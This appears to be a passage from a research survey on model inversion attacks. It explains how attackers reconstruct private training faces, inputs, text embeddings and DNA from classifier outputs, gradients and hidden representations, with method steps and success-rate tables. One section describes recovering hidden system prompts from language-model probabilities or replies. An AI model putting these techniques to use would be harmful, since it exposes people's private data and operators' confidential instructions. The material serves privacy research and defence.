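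A test on handwritten digits shows the benefit of the generator. The target model recognised the digits 0 to 4, and the attacker had public images of only 5 to 9. When GMI was used to recover a 0, it tended to produce a 6, which the target classified as a 0 because it had not been trained on 6s. KEDMI produced recognisable zeros, and its success rate across all five digits was 68 percent, compared with 8 percent for GMI.

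PLG-MI, from *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023), links public images to each victim more explicitly. For every private class, the attacker picks the public images that the target model scores highest for that class and gives them that class's label. A generator trained on these labeled images learns a separate set of lookalikes for each victim, so the search starts closer to its goal.

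Both attacks require more work than GMI before the search begins, because the attacker must run the public images through the target and train a new generator for every model they attack.

### PPA: one ready-made generator for many targets

Attackers who train their own generators also face a limit on image quality. According to Fang and colleagues, small, poor auxiliary datasets restricted such generators to images 64 pixels square. Struppek and colleagues avoided both problems with Plug & Play Attacks (PPA), which uses the published generator StyleGAN2 unchanged. StyleGAN2's developers trained it on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 high-quality photographs. The attacker needs no face dataset and can reuse the same generator against any face classifier, but must know roughly how the private photographs are cropped.

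PPA first generates 2,000 random faces and keeps the 200 that the target scores highest for the victim. It then adjusts their latent codes using a loss function whose gradient stays useful even when the target is already confident, and it randomly crops the images at each step so that the result does not depend on exact pixel positions. Finally, it crops each result in 100 random ways and keeps the 50 results with the highest average score, because false solutions often score close to 1 uncropped but much lower once cropped. PPA leaves out the discriminator, which would pull the images back toward the public photographs.

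Struppek and colleagues used generators trained on FFHQ to compare four attacks on a classifier trained on another celebrity dataset, FaceScrub. GMI succeeded 13 percent of the time, KEDMI 6 percent, VMI 62 percent and PPA 88 percent. VMI and PPA used the same generator, so the 26-point gap between them reflects technique. GMI and KEDMI used simpler generators, so their low scores partly reflect the generator's quality. PPA took about five minutes to produce 200 images, while VMI needed at least 35 minutes of preparation for each victim.

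In another test, Struppek and colleagues replaced StyleGAN2 with a different type of generator that they had trained on FFHQ themselves. PPA's success against one FaceScrub model fell from 94 to 58 percent. Both generators had learned from the same photographs, so an attacker's prior knowledge depends on how well the generator learned from the public data as well as on the data itself.

### PPDG-MI: retuning the generator during the attack

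A generator trained on photographs of other people may rarely produce anything close to the private ones, however well the attacker searches. *A Closer Look at GAN Priors* (2024) addresses this with an attack called IF-GMI, which adjusts the latent code first and then the generator's intermediate vectors, layer by layer. The attack can therefore produce images that no latent code would give. A limit on the size of each adjustment keeps the images realistic.

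*Pseudo-Private Data Guided Model Inversion Attacks*, by Peng, Han and colleagues, also from 2024, changes the generator itself. Its method, PPDG-MI, runs an ordinary attack, selects the reconstructions that still score highly when randomly altered, and retrains the generator slightly so that it produces more images like them. The attacker can then repeat the attack with the new generator. Attackers who trained the original generator retrain it on both the public images and the selected reconstructions. Those using a ready-made generator may not have the public images, so they retrain it on the reconstructions alone and make smaller, local changes.

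PPDG-MI needs no new data, only more computation. With StyleGAN2 and classifiers trained on CelebA, one round of its best version raised PPA's success from 81 to 89 percent on one classifier and from 65 to 73 percent on another. Retraining took about as long as the attack. The gains were less consistent with smaller, self-trained generators. KEDMI with FFHQ as public data improved only from 41.2 to 41.5 percent, although retraining took 55 times as long as the attack.

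This method risks being circular. If the early reconstructions share a mistake that the target scores highly, retraining makes the mistake more common. Peng and colleagues found that choosing reconstructions with high, stable scores worked better than choosing at random, but the attacker can still judge them only by the target's scores.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can produce a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) uses one in place of the adversarial generator. Its attack, Diff-MI, trains the diffusion model on public images with the same kind of labels as PLG-MI, then adjusts a few of the model's layers so that the target recognises the images it produces. To reconstruct a face, the attacker adjusts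 an image until it both fits what the diffusion model has learned about the victim's class and gets a high score from the target.

Li and colleagues used public images from three sources to run four attacks against the same VGG16 classifier, which was trained on CelebA. The last column shows the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better for the attacker) when the public images also came from CelebA.

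| Attack | Success with CelebA as public data | With FFHQ | With FaceScrub | Distance (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | 23% | 8% | 11% | 28 |
| KEDMI | 63% | 34% | 39% | 30 |
| PLG-MI | 97% | 87% | 83% | 33 |
| Diff-MI | 93% | 78% | 75% | 24 |

PLG-MI has the highest success rate, but its images are the furthest from the private ones. Li and colleagues explain that an adversarial generator can drift from realistic faces as the search optimizes for a higher score. Participants in their user study preferred the more faithful images even where the success rate was lower, so Diff-MI may reveal more to a human than its position in the table suggests.

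The gap between PPA and Diff-MI depends heavily on image size. With FFHQ as the public source, PPA succeeded 23 percent of the time and Diff-MI 95 percent on images 64 pixels square, but at 224 pixels the rates were 77 and 91 percent. PPA is designed for large images, so the first result is weak evidence of how well it works where most attackers would use it.

Attacks that use diffusion models differ in the prior knowledge they require. Unstoppable, an attack by Zhou and colleagues, trains a diffusion model with only the target's hard labels. DiffMI, an attack on face embeddings, uses a ready-made diffusion model and needs no training for the particular target.

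Matched experiments matter because results for the same attack vary between papers. Four papers report success rates of 28, 21, 23 and 18 percent for GMI against a VGG16 classifier trained on CelebA, with public images also from CelebA. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues keep the best of five attempts, while Chen and colleagues average over five. Comparing GMI's result in one paper with KEDMI's in another would mix such differences between papers with the difference between the attacks.

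### When public and private data differ

In nearly all these experiments, the public and private photographs show different people. They can also be different kinds of pictures, with different lighting, cropping or backgrounds. Early evaluations mostly avoided this second difference by splitting one dataset into a private and a public part. A real attacker who downloads faces from the internet would rarely get such a close match.

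Every attack in the table above succeeds less often when the public images come from another dataset. With FFHQ, KEDMI loses almost half its success rate, while PLG-MI loses only about a tenth. The attacks that make the most use of the target's responses to public images lose the least success here. But in the comparison by Struppek and colleagues, which used larger images and a different target, KEDMI did worse than GMI. They suggest that when the public data are a poor match, a generator trained around one target may learn to produce images that fool that target. Using the target to shape the generator can therefore reduce the effect of a mismatch or make it worse.

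Some of the mismatch is easy to repair. When Zhang and colleagues replaced CelebA with a smaller set of public figures, many in sunglasses, GMI's success rate on one classifier fell from 77 to 56 percent. Rotating the public photographs to level the eyes and cropping out the background raised the rate to 70 percent. (The attacker probably had a masked photograph in these tests, since GMI reached only 46 percent without a damaged copy.) The amount of public data mattered less. Reducing it from 1,000 people to 100 lowered the success rate by only 6 or 7 points on the three classifiers tested.

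Preparation may also explain why two papers disagree about how useful FaceScrub is as a public dataset. Chen and colleagues found that KEDMI's success fell from 72 percent to 36 percent with FFHQ and to 13 percent with FaceScrub, and they blamed FaceScrub's low resolution, poor lighting and partial faces. Li and colleagues used a cleaned and aligned version of FaceScrub and got 39 percent, slightly better than with FFHQ.

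Struppek and colleagues tested a much larger mismatch by giving PPA a generator trained on faces in works of art. Success fell from 94 to 75 percent against a network trained on FaceScrub, and from 83 to 37 percent against one of the same design trained on CelebA. The attack revealed features of some people and failed for others, probably because the art collection contains too few kinds of faces. An average success rate can therefore hide large differences in risk, since people who resemble someone in the public data may be far more exposed than others.

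Peng and colleagues trained generators on public and private images mixed in different proportions, and measured the statistical gap between each mixture and the private data. Attack success fell steadily as the gap grew. This supports the view that similarity matters, but a mixture with more private images also contains more of what the attacker is trying to recover. The experiment therefore also tests the strongest kind of knowledge in the opening table, and the two effects are hard to separate.

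There is less evidence for images other than faces. Zhang and colleagues attacked a classifier of chest X-rays and reported success rates of 71 percent for GMI and 14 percent for pixel search. The public X-rays came from the same collection as the private ones and differed only in their diagnoses, which is close to the best case for the attacker. Each class was a disease rather than a person, so a successful attack did not expose any one patient's scan.

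### Where these attacks stand in late 2026

GMI and KEDMI now serve mainly as points of comparison, and their results are a poor guide to what a current attacker could do. PPA, IF-GMI and PPDG-MI are still in regular use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) treats all three as the state of the art for high-resolution images, and Smith and colleagues run PPA and IF-GMI with the same FFHQ generator that Struppek and colleagues used in 2022. Much of the recent progress has been in the search. For example, Zhou and colleagues describe AlignMI, a 2025 method that averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of an image and needs no new data or training. Researchers still typically assume, much as they did four years ago, that the attacker has a good public generator of the right kind of image.

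Defenders can also exploit that assumption, because the search begins with strangers' faces. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tracked the search and found that an ordinary classifier gives high scores only to images near the victim, so an attacker can get closer by following rising scores. Three existing defences make the classifier overconfident about strangers, so the attack stops early at the wrong face. However, the defended classifier also mistakes real strangers for people it was trained to recognise. A training method called Input Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, avoids that problem. It cut PPA's success against a FaceScrub model from 86 to 11 percent and lowered the model's accuracy by 1.75 points. Smith and colleagues found that attacks leak more when researchers adapt them to each model, which suggests that a determined attacker might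 do better than 11 percent.

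## Outputs: full scores, labels only, explanations and generated text

Most of the image attacks described so far follow gradients through the target model, which requires its parameters. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep the parameters secret and decide how much each answer contains. It might return a label, a full list of scores, or scores with an explanation. An attacker who gets less information in each answer needs more queries, a surrogate model or a stronger prior.

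### How much one answer can carry

A label that can take M values carries at most log₂ M bits. That limit is about 10 bits for 1,000 classes, and a label reaches it only when every class is equally likely. If half of the attacker's queries return the same class and the rest are spread evenly over the other 999, each label carries about 6 bits on average. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses the same limit to study how compressing a model changes what its answers reveal.

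A vector of 1,000 scores takes up 32,000 bits if the service sends each as a 32-bit number. It holds less information than that because the scores add up to one and most are close to zero, but it can still hold far more than a label.

Scores also help an attacker work out how to change an image. Suppose the model gives a candidate image a score of 0.30 for the victim and 0.50 for someone else, and a small change to the image raises the victim's score to 0.32. An attacker who sees the scores knows that the change helped and can continue in that direction. With only labels, the attacker gets the same wrong name both times and learns something new only when a change moves the image across the boundary between two classes.

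The 10-bit limit applies to each query, and attackers can send many. Ten thousand labels could in theory carry about 100,000 bits, roughly the size of an uncompressed 64-by-64-pixel colour photograph. The limit therefore sets a minimum number of queries but does not show that labels are safe.

### Full scores: inverse networks and guided search

In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart searched over pixels to raise the victim's confidence score. According to Zhou and colleagues, the search uses denoising and sharpening to keep the image plausible. An attacker without the model's parameters could estimate the gradient by changing one number at a time and watching the score. Each step would take more than 12,000 queries for a 64-by-64 colour image, but about 100 if the attacker searched over a generator's 100-number latent code instead.

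Yang and colleagues avoided the search altogether in 2019 by training an inverse network, g, on public images x₁, x₂, … and the scores that the target gave them. In its simplest form, training minimises

sum over i of ‖g(f(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖²

This takes one query per public image and none afterwards. The attacker uses the public images in place of the missing parameters and doesn't need to know who is in the private data.

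An attacker can use the inverse network to reconstruct a photograph from its scores or, without such scores, can try to produce a typical image of a person in the training set. Later comparisons test only the second use, and the network does badly. In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022) gave it a vector with a one for the victim and zeros for everyone else, and it succeeded less than 2 percent of the time on CelebA faces. Real score vectors are rarely so extreme, so the network had probably seen few like it in training. The result is weak evidence about how well the network reconstructs a photograph from its scores.

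Other score-based attacks search through a face generator. MIRROR (2022) uses a genetic algorithm with a ready-made StyleGAN, and keeps the candidates within the range where StyleGAN produces natural images. RLB-MI, from Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, replaces the genetic algorithm with a program, called an agent, that learns from rewards. Given a current latent code s, the agent proposes a code a, and the attack moves to

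s′ = αs + (1 − α)a

The agent's reward is

2 log f_y(G(s′)) + 2 log f_y(G(a)) + 8 log m

where f_y is the victim's score and m is the gap between the victim's score and the highest other score for the image G(s′). If the gap is zero or negative, the attack uses a tiny positive number instead. Until the victim comes out on top, then, the last term stays at its floor and only the first two guide the search.

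A high value of the factor α keeps more of the random starting point, so the results vary more. In their main experiments, Han and colleagues set α to zero and allowed one step per attempt, so the agent learned to propose a single code with a high reward. They trained a new agent for each victim with 40,000 attempts, which implies at least 40,000 queries. With a smaller dataset of 50 people, success peaked at about 25,000 attempts and then declined as the agent overfitted to the target.

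Han and colleagues compared attacks with different access on three networks trained on CelebA:

| Attack | What the attacker uses | VGG16 | ResNet-152 | Face.evoLVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | Parameters | 19% | 30% | 25% |
| KEDMI | Parameters | 70% | 77% | 74% |
| Yang's inverse network | Scores | 8% | 4% | 11% |
| MIRROR | Scores | 41% | 57% | 53% |
| RLB-MI | Scores | 66% | 80% | 79% |
| BREP-MI | Labels | 58% | 73% | 72% |

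RLB-MI beat KEDMI on two of the three networks without access to any parameters, although newer white-box attacks such as PLG-MI are considerably stronger than KEDMI. MIRROR did worse than BREP-MI, which uses only labels. That result may understate how well MIRROR performs, because Han and colleagues ran it with the same generator as most of the other attacks rather than the StyleGAN it was designed for.

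Much of RLB-MI's advantage comes from its learning algorithm. When Han and colleagues changed the algorithm but kept the same scores and generator, success on the Face.evoLVe network ranged from 38 to 79 percent. The prior also mattered. With FFHQ instead of CelebA as the public data, RLB-MI, BREP-MI and KEDMI succeeded against that network 43, 41 and 43 percent of the time. With a poorly matched generator, access to scores or even parameters gave these attacks almost no advantage over access to labels alone.

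Attacks also need fewer queries than they used to. SMILE, the attack in *From Head to Tail* (2025), first trains a surrogate on public images that the target has scored. Many of the strangers in these images usually resemble a few of the private people, and hardly any resemble the rest, so SMILE uses training methods designed for rare classes. The surrogate then supplies good starting points for a search that needs no gradients from the target. SMILE outperformed earlier score-based attacks using about 5 percent as many queries.

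### Labels only: probing the boundary or training a surrogate

BREP-MI, the attack by Kahla and colleagues, replaces the missing scores with extra queries. It relies on the idea that an image far from any boundary with another class is more typical of the victim than one near the edge. The attacker generates random faces until the target gives one the victim's label, then repeats these steps:

1. Pick 32 random points on a sphere of radius R around the current latent code, and query the image each one produces.
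2. If all 32 get the victim's label, save the current code and make the sphere 30 percent larger.
3. Otherwise, average the directions of the points that got another label, and move the opposite way. If the new code loses the victim's label, undo the move and try again.

With just four points, to the north, south, east and west, and a different label only in the east, the attack would move west. In symbols, the update direction is

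(1/N) × sum over n of Φ(z + Ruₙ)uₙ

where z is the current code, N is the number of points, uₙ is the direction of point n, and Φ is 0 for the victim's label and −1 for any other. The attack uses only whether each label is the victim's, so each query gives it at most one bit.

For a linear model, Kahla and colleagues prove that this direction approaches the true gradient as the sphere grows. For a neural network, the estimate improves at first and then gets worse, because a large sphere reaches regions where the boundary has a different shape. In a test on 300 people, images saved at a radius of 2 were right 23 percent of the time. Success rose to 80 percent at a radius of 12.6, which the attack reached for 71 percent of the people, and fell at the larger radii it reached for only a few. An attacker can't locate this peak without the private photographs, but the standard stopping rule still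 gave a 76 percent success rate overall.

Kahla and colleagues estimate that a good image takes 10,000 to 16,000 queries, which is consistent with their step counts. Their attack took an average of 336 steps to reach a radius of 7.4 and 503 to reach 9.7, or about 10,800 and 16,100 queries at 32 per step. These figures exclude the search for a starting image, which adds about 5,000 queries if only one generated face in 5,000 gets the victim's label. Han and colleagues point out that this search may never succeed for some victims.

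*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023) presents LOKT, which uses a surrogate model in place of the target's scores. LOKT trains a generator to produce a face for each person in the private training data, and the target labels each face. The surrogate learns from those labels, so if the generator aims for person 12 and the target labels the image as person 340, the surrogate learns it as person 340. The surrogate's feedback then improves the generator, which gradually produces more faces for the people who were rare at first. An attack on this surrogate succeeded 42 percent of the time. The same attack succeeded only 6 percent of the time on a surrogate trained on public photographs labelled by the target, partly because some people in the private data resemble almost nobody in the public data.

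A copy trained only on labels can reproduce the target's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this happens because networks learn broad patterns before exceptions. Faces that clearly show a person's features therefore tend to get high scores from both models, so an image that scores highly on the copy will often score highly on the target.

The full version of LOKT trains three surrogates on images from the generator and runs a white-box attack on the surrogates. Against a Face.evoLVe model trained on CelebA, LOKT succeeded 94 percent of the time with 12.7 million queries, compared with 74 percent and 18.0 million for BREP-MI. Against a ResNet-152 model, LOKT succeeded 92 percent of the time and BREP-MI 71 percent, with similar numbers of queries.

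LOKT's saving of about 30 percent in queries depends on how many people are attacked, since only BREP-MI needs new queries for each victim. If Nguyen and colleagues attacked 300 people, as Kahla and colleagues did, then BREP-MI used about 60,000 queries per person, and LOKT needs fewer queries in total only above about 210 people. For a single victim, LOKT needs hundreds of times as many queries as BREP-MI. The figure of 60,000 is far higher than Kahla and colleagues report, perhaps because it covers several attempts at each person. Five attempts per person would mean about 12,000 queries per attempt.

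LOKT's lead over BREP-MI on faces may not hold for other images. Liu and Zhu ran both attacks on a compressed classifier of 150 irises, using a single surrogate for LOKT. BREP-MI succeeded 66 percent of the time and LOKT less than 9 percent.

Two other attacks convert labels into input for existing methods. *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) estimates how far records lie from the decision boundary, converts the distances into approximate scores, and trains an inverse network on them. *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) relies on a stronger prior, a diffusion model trained on public images that the target has labelled. Once trained, the diffusion model can produce reconstructions without a search or further queries to the target.

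Liu and Zhu's tests on uncompressed models give a rough idea of how much scores help an attacker. RLB-MI, which uses scores, succeeded more often than BREP-MI, which uses only labels, on faces (58 against 52 percent), irises (91 against 66) and palmprints (54 against 20). RLB-MI had up to 10,000 attempts per person, while BREP-MI had 100,000 queries plus those for its starting point. The two attacks use different search methods, so scores may not explain the whole difference.

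### What happens when the gradient disappears

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with less precision, for example as 8-bit integers, so that the model runs faster and uses less memory. It can also stop white-box attacks as a side effect. Rounding turns a smooth function into a staircase, which is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is usually zero. When Liu and Zhu ran PLG-MI against palmprint classifiers in 8-bit integer form, the gradient was zero for one network and unavailable for the other.

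The scores remained useful when Liu and Zhu ran attacks that don't need gradients on a separate set of quantised palmprint models, covering 50 people. They counted an attack as successful only if both the target model and an independent classifier recognised the right person.

| Precision | Model accuracy | RLB-MI (scores) | BREP-MI (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99% | 54% | 20% |
| 8-bit | 98% | 40% | 30% |
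| 6-bit | 98% | 28% | 18% |
| 4-bit | 60% | 32% | 20% |

RLB-MI recovered 27 of the 50 palms at full precision and still recovered 20 at 8 bits, while BREP-MI went from 10 to 15. With so few people, the smaller differences in the table could easily be chance. But blocking the gradient clearly did not protect a model whose scores or labels remained visible.

The information in the predictions helps explain this. Liu and Zhu estimated how much a class drawn at random according to the model's scores reveals about the input. For 50 classes the maximum is 5.6 bits. The estimate was 5.4 bits for the full-precision model and changed little at 8-bit or 6-bit precision, but it fell to 3.8 bits when both weights and intermediate values had 4-bit precision. Moderate quantisation therefore removes the gradient but leaves most of this information. An attacker who holds the parameters could also replace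 the staircase with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, as Liu and Zhu do when they fine-tune their own quantised models.

Stronger quantisation can reduce leakage, but often by making the model much less accurate. On iris images, 4-bit precision cut RLB-MI's success rate from 91 to 34 percent, but the model's accuracy fell from 95 to 21 percent. When Liu and Zhu tuned the rounding to restore accuracy to 93 percent, the attack's success rate rose back to 87 percent. The result was better on palmprints, where the tuned 4-bit model was 97 percent accurate and RLB-MI succeeded only 26 percent of the time.

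### Explanations, next-token probabilities and generated text

Some services also return explanations, such as a saliency map that marks the pixels that most affected the result. One common version is the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to each pixel, so a service that returns it in full gives an attacker some of what they would compute with white-box access. Even a simplified map shows where the important features are, which a list of scores does not.

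Zhou and colleagues describe a 2021 attack that adds these maps to an inverse network like Yang's. The attacker queries the target with public images, collects the predictions and explanations, and trains the network to rebuild each image from both. Someone who later obtains the prediction and explanation for a private image can reconstruct it, so the victim is the person who submitted the image.

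Attackers can use a language model's output probabilities to recover a hidden prompt, such as the instructions that a company places before each user's message. This is possible because the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) depends on all the preceding text. In Logit2prompt, a 2024 attack by Morris and colleagues, the attacker trains a second language model to reconstruct the preceding text from one list of these probabilities. The list is much longer than the vectors a language model normally takes as input, so the attack splits it into blocks and converts each block into a vector of the right size.

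PILS (2025) uses the probabilities from several successive tokens and compresses them first. A language model computes its next-token probabilities from a hidden vector h as p = softmax(Wh). Taking the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities removes the softmax's shared divisor:

log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

where wᵢ is the row of W for token i. Each ratio gives one linear equation in h. If h has 4,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, 4,000 suitable ratios contain everything in the full list. The attacker doesn't need W, because a trained network can learn to read the ratios directly. The size of an output can thus greatly overstate how much it contains. A full list of next-token probabilities can also be equivalent to a hidden representation, even though the service treats it as an ordinary output.

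Output2prompt (2024) reconstructs a model's hidden instructions from generated text alone, so hiding the probabilities doesn't remove the risk. The attacker sends the model several different messages while the instructions stay the same, and a second network combines the replies to infer those instructions. Each reply reveals only part of the prompt, so extra queries again make up for a less detailed output.

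### Whether label-only access is the realistic case

Whether an attacker can realistically expect scores or only labels depends on the service. Zhou and colleagues list labels, scores, text and embeddings among the outputs of cloud services. Kahla and colleagues call label-only access more realistic because services for ordinary users don't need to show raw scores, and Ye and colleagues write that model owners usually release only labels and hide the scores as a defence. This is plausible for an app that unlocks a door or sorts photographs. But a hospital may want scores so that doctors can review uncertain cases, and a bank may want to set its own threshold for suspected fraud.

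Hiding the scores also protects a model less than it seems to, at least on faces, where it mainly increases the work an attack requires. BREP-MI came within 8 percentage points of RLB-MI on all three CelebA networks, and LOKT did better still in separate tests.

One objection is that query limits and monitoring matter more than the type of output. Kahla and colleagues note that some online services limit queries per minute and others may ban users who send unusually many. At one query per second, the 16,000 queries for BREP-MI would take about four and a half hours, the 40,000 for RLB-MI about 11 hours, and the 12.7 million for LOKT almost five months. A limit that prevents someone from copying the whole model may therefore do little to slow an attack on one person.

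Monitoring could catch some of the faster attacks. BREP-MI sends thousands of similar artificial faces, most of them near the boundary of one person's class, which would look strange in a face recognition service's logs. An attacker who trains an inverse network can send ordinary photographs, one query each, and would be harder to tell from a normal customer. Attackers can also spread their queries over time or across accounts. Zhou and colleagues consider it an open question whether a service can flag these attacks without hurting legitimate users.

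Query limits matter only while the company controls access to the model. If the model runs on a phone or a customer's computer, the company may be unable to count queries, and anyone who extracts the parameters can run the model as often as they like.

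## Internals: parameters, gradients and hidden representations

An attacker who extracts a model's parameters from a phone can compute gradients through it and read the hidden representation at any layer for any input they supply. They still don't have the hidden representation that the model computed for someone else's photograph. Researchers often call both parameters and hidden representations "internals", and Zhou and colleagues group them under one principle. But parameters come from training and can reveal something about the people in the training set, while a hidden representation is a record about the person whose input produced it.

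An attacker may have either without the other:

| | No representation of the victim's input | A representation of the victim's input |
|---|---|---|
| **No parameters** | A customer who sees only scores or labels | A thief who copies a database of face embeddings |
| **Parameters** | Someone who downloads a released face classifier | The operator of a server that runs the later layers of a public model for a user |

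### What gradients add to the search

In an attack that searches through a generator G, the attacker needs to know how to change the latent code z. The chain rule gives the answer in two parts:

∇_z L = Jᵀ ∇ₓL

Here x = G(z) is the candidate image, ∇ₓL lists how the loss changes with each pixel, and J lists how each pixel changes with each number in z. The attacker can compute J because they have the generator. With the target's parameters, they can also compute all of ∇ₓL in one backward pass. An attacker with only scores would have to estimate the gradient's direction from many queries. How much this helps depends on which loss the attacker differentiates and where the gradient points.

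Most of the white-box attacks described earlier minimise the negative logarithm of the victim's confidence score. Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, argue that this loss is a poor guide. Written with logits, it is

−l_k + log(sum over j of exp(l_j))

where k is the victim's class. The search can reduce it by raising l_k or by lowering the other logits. Take logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, which give the first class a score of 0.66. If the other two drop to −1.0 and −2.0, the score rises to 0.94, although the victim's own logit hasn't moved.

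Their attack, LOMMA, makes two changes. The first is a new loss:

−l_k + λ‖p − p_reg‖²

The vector p is the target's last hidden representation of the candidate image, and l_k is the product of p with the trained weights for class k. The search could raise l_k just by making p longer, so the second term keeps p near p_reg, a typical vector that the attacker estimates from public images.

The second change deals with images that fit the quirks of one network. Of 1,500 images that KEDMI reconstructed, 26.7 percent had a low loss on the target but a high loss on another face classifier. LOMMA therefore trains three networks of different designs to match the target's outputs on public images and averages the loss over the target and these copies.

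Nguyen and colleagues ran GMI and KEDMI with and without each change, on three networks trained on CelebA:

| Target and attack | Original attack | With the new loss | With the copies | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152, GMI | 31% | 79% | 61% | 82% |
| IR152, KEDMI | 81% | 92% | 85% | 93% |
| Face.evoLve, GMI | 27% | 62% | 74% | 82% |
| Face.evoLve, KEDMI | 81% | 93% | 85% | 93% |
| VGG16, GMI | 19% | 70% | 52% | 78% |
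| VGG16, KEDMI | 74% | 89% | 82% | 90% |

With both changes, GMI beat the original KEDMI on all three networks, even though GMI's generator was not trained on the target's scores. An attacker who uses the parameters well can make up for a less specialised generator. The changes also help when the public images are a poor match. With FFHQ as the public data, they raised KEDMI's success against IR152 from 53 to 77 percent.

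Only part of this gain depends on having the parameters. The new loss needs the logit and the last hidden representation, neither of which an attacker can get from a list of scores. But an attacker who sees only scores could still train the copies, using the target's outputs on public images. Most of the improvement for KEDMI came from the new loss, though for GMI against Face.evoLve the copies alone helped more than the loss did.

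#### Gradients that point away from realistic images

The gradient is often a poor guide to a realistic face. In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the gradient, ∇ₓL, lies along the directions in which the generator can change its image. They projected the gradient onto those directions and divided the length of the projection by the length of the gradient. The score ranges from 0, when none of the gradient lies along those directions, to 1, when all of it does.

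A random vector scores about √(k/d), where k is the number of independent directions and d is the number of pixel values. For a 100-number latent code and a 64-by-64 colour image, that is √(100/12,288), or about 0.09. On ordinary face classifiers, the gradients scored only slightly higher than random vectors, so most of the gradient would move the image away from anything the generator can produce. Multiplying by Jᵀ discards that part, which helps explain why searching through a generator finds faces while searching over pixels finds noise.

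Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned face classifiers so that their gradients aligned better with realistic images. As one network's score on a related measure rose from 0.18 to 0.34, its accuracy fell from 97 to 94 percent, but the attack's success rose from 78 to 81 percent. At a score of 0.41, accuracy was 92 percent and the attack's success fell to 70 percent. The initial rise in the attack's success is small, but less accurate models usually leak less.

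Their attack, AlignMI, leaves the target unchanged and tries to remove the noise from its gradient. At each step it makes 50 altered copies of the candidate image and averages their gradients. The parts that vary from copy to copy tend to cancel. One version adds random noise to the copies, and the other crops, flips or slightly rotates them. Both versions use PPA with a generator trained on FFHQ:

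| Private data and target | PPA | With noisy copies | With cropped, flipped and rotated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 86% | 88% | 91% |
| CelebA, DenseNet-121 | 82% | 86% | 89% |
| CelebA, ResNeSt-50 | 71% | 76% | 79% |
| FaceScrub, ResNet-18 | 82% | 84% | 94% |
| FaceScrub, DenseNet-121 | 76% | 80% | 85% |
| FaceScrub, ResNeSt-50 | 71% | 73% | 84% |

The cropped copies probably work better because classifiers rarely see noisy images in training, so noise can lower their confidence. AlignMI took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long as PPA alone. An attacker with fixed computing time would also want to know how well PPA does when given the same extra time.

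### Inference and training split between two parties

In split inference, the server's operator can try to recover the photograph that produced the vector v, rather than a typical image of its class. Zecheng He, Tianwei Zhang and Ruby Lee studied this attack in 2019 for the three attackers introduced earlier, who differ in their access to the phone's layers (a).

An attacker who has the parameters of a runs the usual search over pixels, minimising ‖a(x) − v‖² plus a penalty on large differences between neighbouring pixels. An attacker who can only query a trains an inverse network instead.

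The third attacker can't query the earlier layers, a, but runs the server and so has the later layers, b. They keep b fixed and train a stand-in for the earlier layers so that the two together classify the attacker's own images correctly. Since b can only use vectors laid out in a particular way, the stand-in has to learn a layout similar to that of a. The attacker then runs the search with the stand-in in place of a. Having the parameters of one part of a model thus helps the attacker reconstruct another part.

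He, Zhang and Lee found that recovered images were recognisable when the phone ran only the model's first few layers, and that recovery got worse when it ran more. This result encouraged the idea that depth protects the input. Later work on language models has put that idea to much harder tests.

#### A server that watches and a server that alters training

Split learning uses the same division of layers between device and server during training. For each training example, the participant's device sends the output vector of its layers to the server, which computes the loss and returns the gradient that the device needs to update those layers. A passive server follows this procedure and tries to invert the vectors it receives. This is harder because the device's layers change throughout training.

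A dishonest server can choose what a participant's layers learn. In an attack that Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi published in 2021, the server first trains its own encoder and decoder on public images, so that it can turn the encoder's vectors back into images. It also trains a discriminator to tell those vectors from the participant's. Instead of the gradients for the intended task, the server sends back gradients that make the participant's vectors harder to tell apart from its encoder's. The participant's layers gradually learn to encode images as the server's encoder does, and the server's decoder can then reconstruct the private images.

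The two servers see the same kind of vectors and may have the same public images, but only one can influence training, a capability that NIST lists separately from knowledge. That server controls how the participant's layers work, so it doesn't need to find out. But it runs a greater risk of detection, because its gradients don't train those layers for the intended task, and a participant who checks progress may notice that something is wrong.

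### Embeddings of text and DNA

A company might convert its documents into embeddings and store the embeddings with an outside search provider, assuming that nobody can read the documents from them.

Vec2Text, a 2023 attack by Morris and colleagues, challenges that assumption without using the embedding model's parameters. The attacker trains a language model to guess the text from its embedding, then embeds the guess with the real embedding model. A second language model receives the guess, its embedding and the victim's embedding, and writes a better guess. Repeating the embedding and correction brings the two embeddings closer together. Vec2Text recovered 92 percent of 32-token passages exactly, and most full names from a set of clinical notes.

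This attack requires the victim's embedding, training text, and the ability to query the embedding model during training and for each correction. An attacker who can't query the model would need a substitute for it. The attack works on a single vector for the whole passage. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) point out in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* that a vector for every token provides more information, because an attacker can use it to recover the text one position at a time.

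Researchers have also begun to share DNA embeddings instead of sequences. A leak would be permanent, since people can't change their genomes, and it would also expose their relatives. In *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026) tested three DNA models that embed a sequence as the average of the vectors at all its positions. For each model, they trained a decoder on stretches of the public human reference genome and their embeddings, then tested it on stretches it had not seen.

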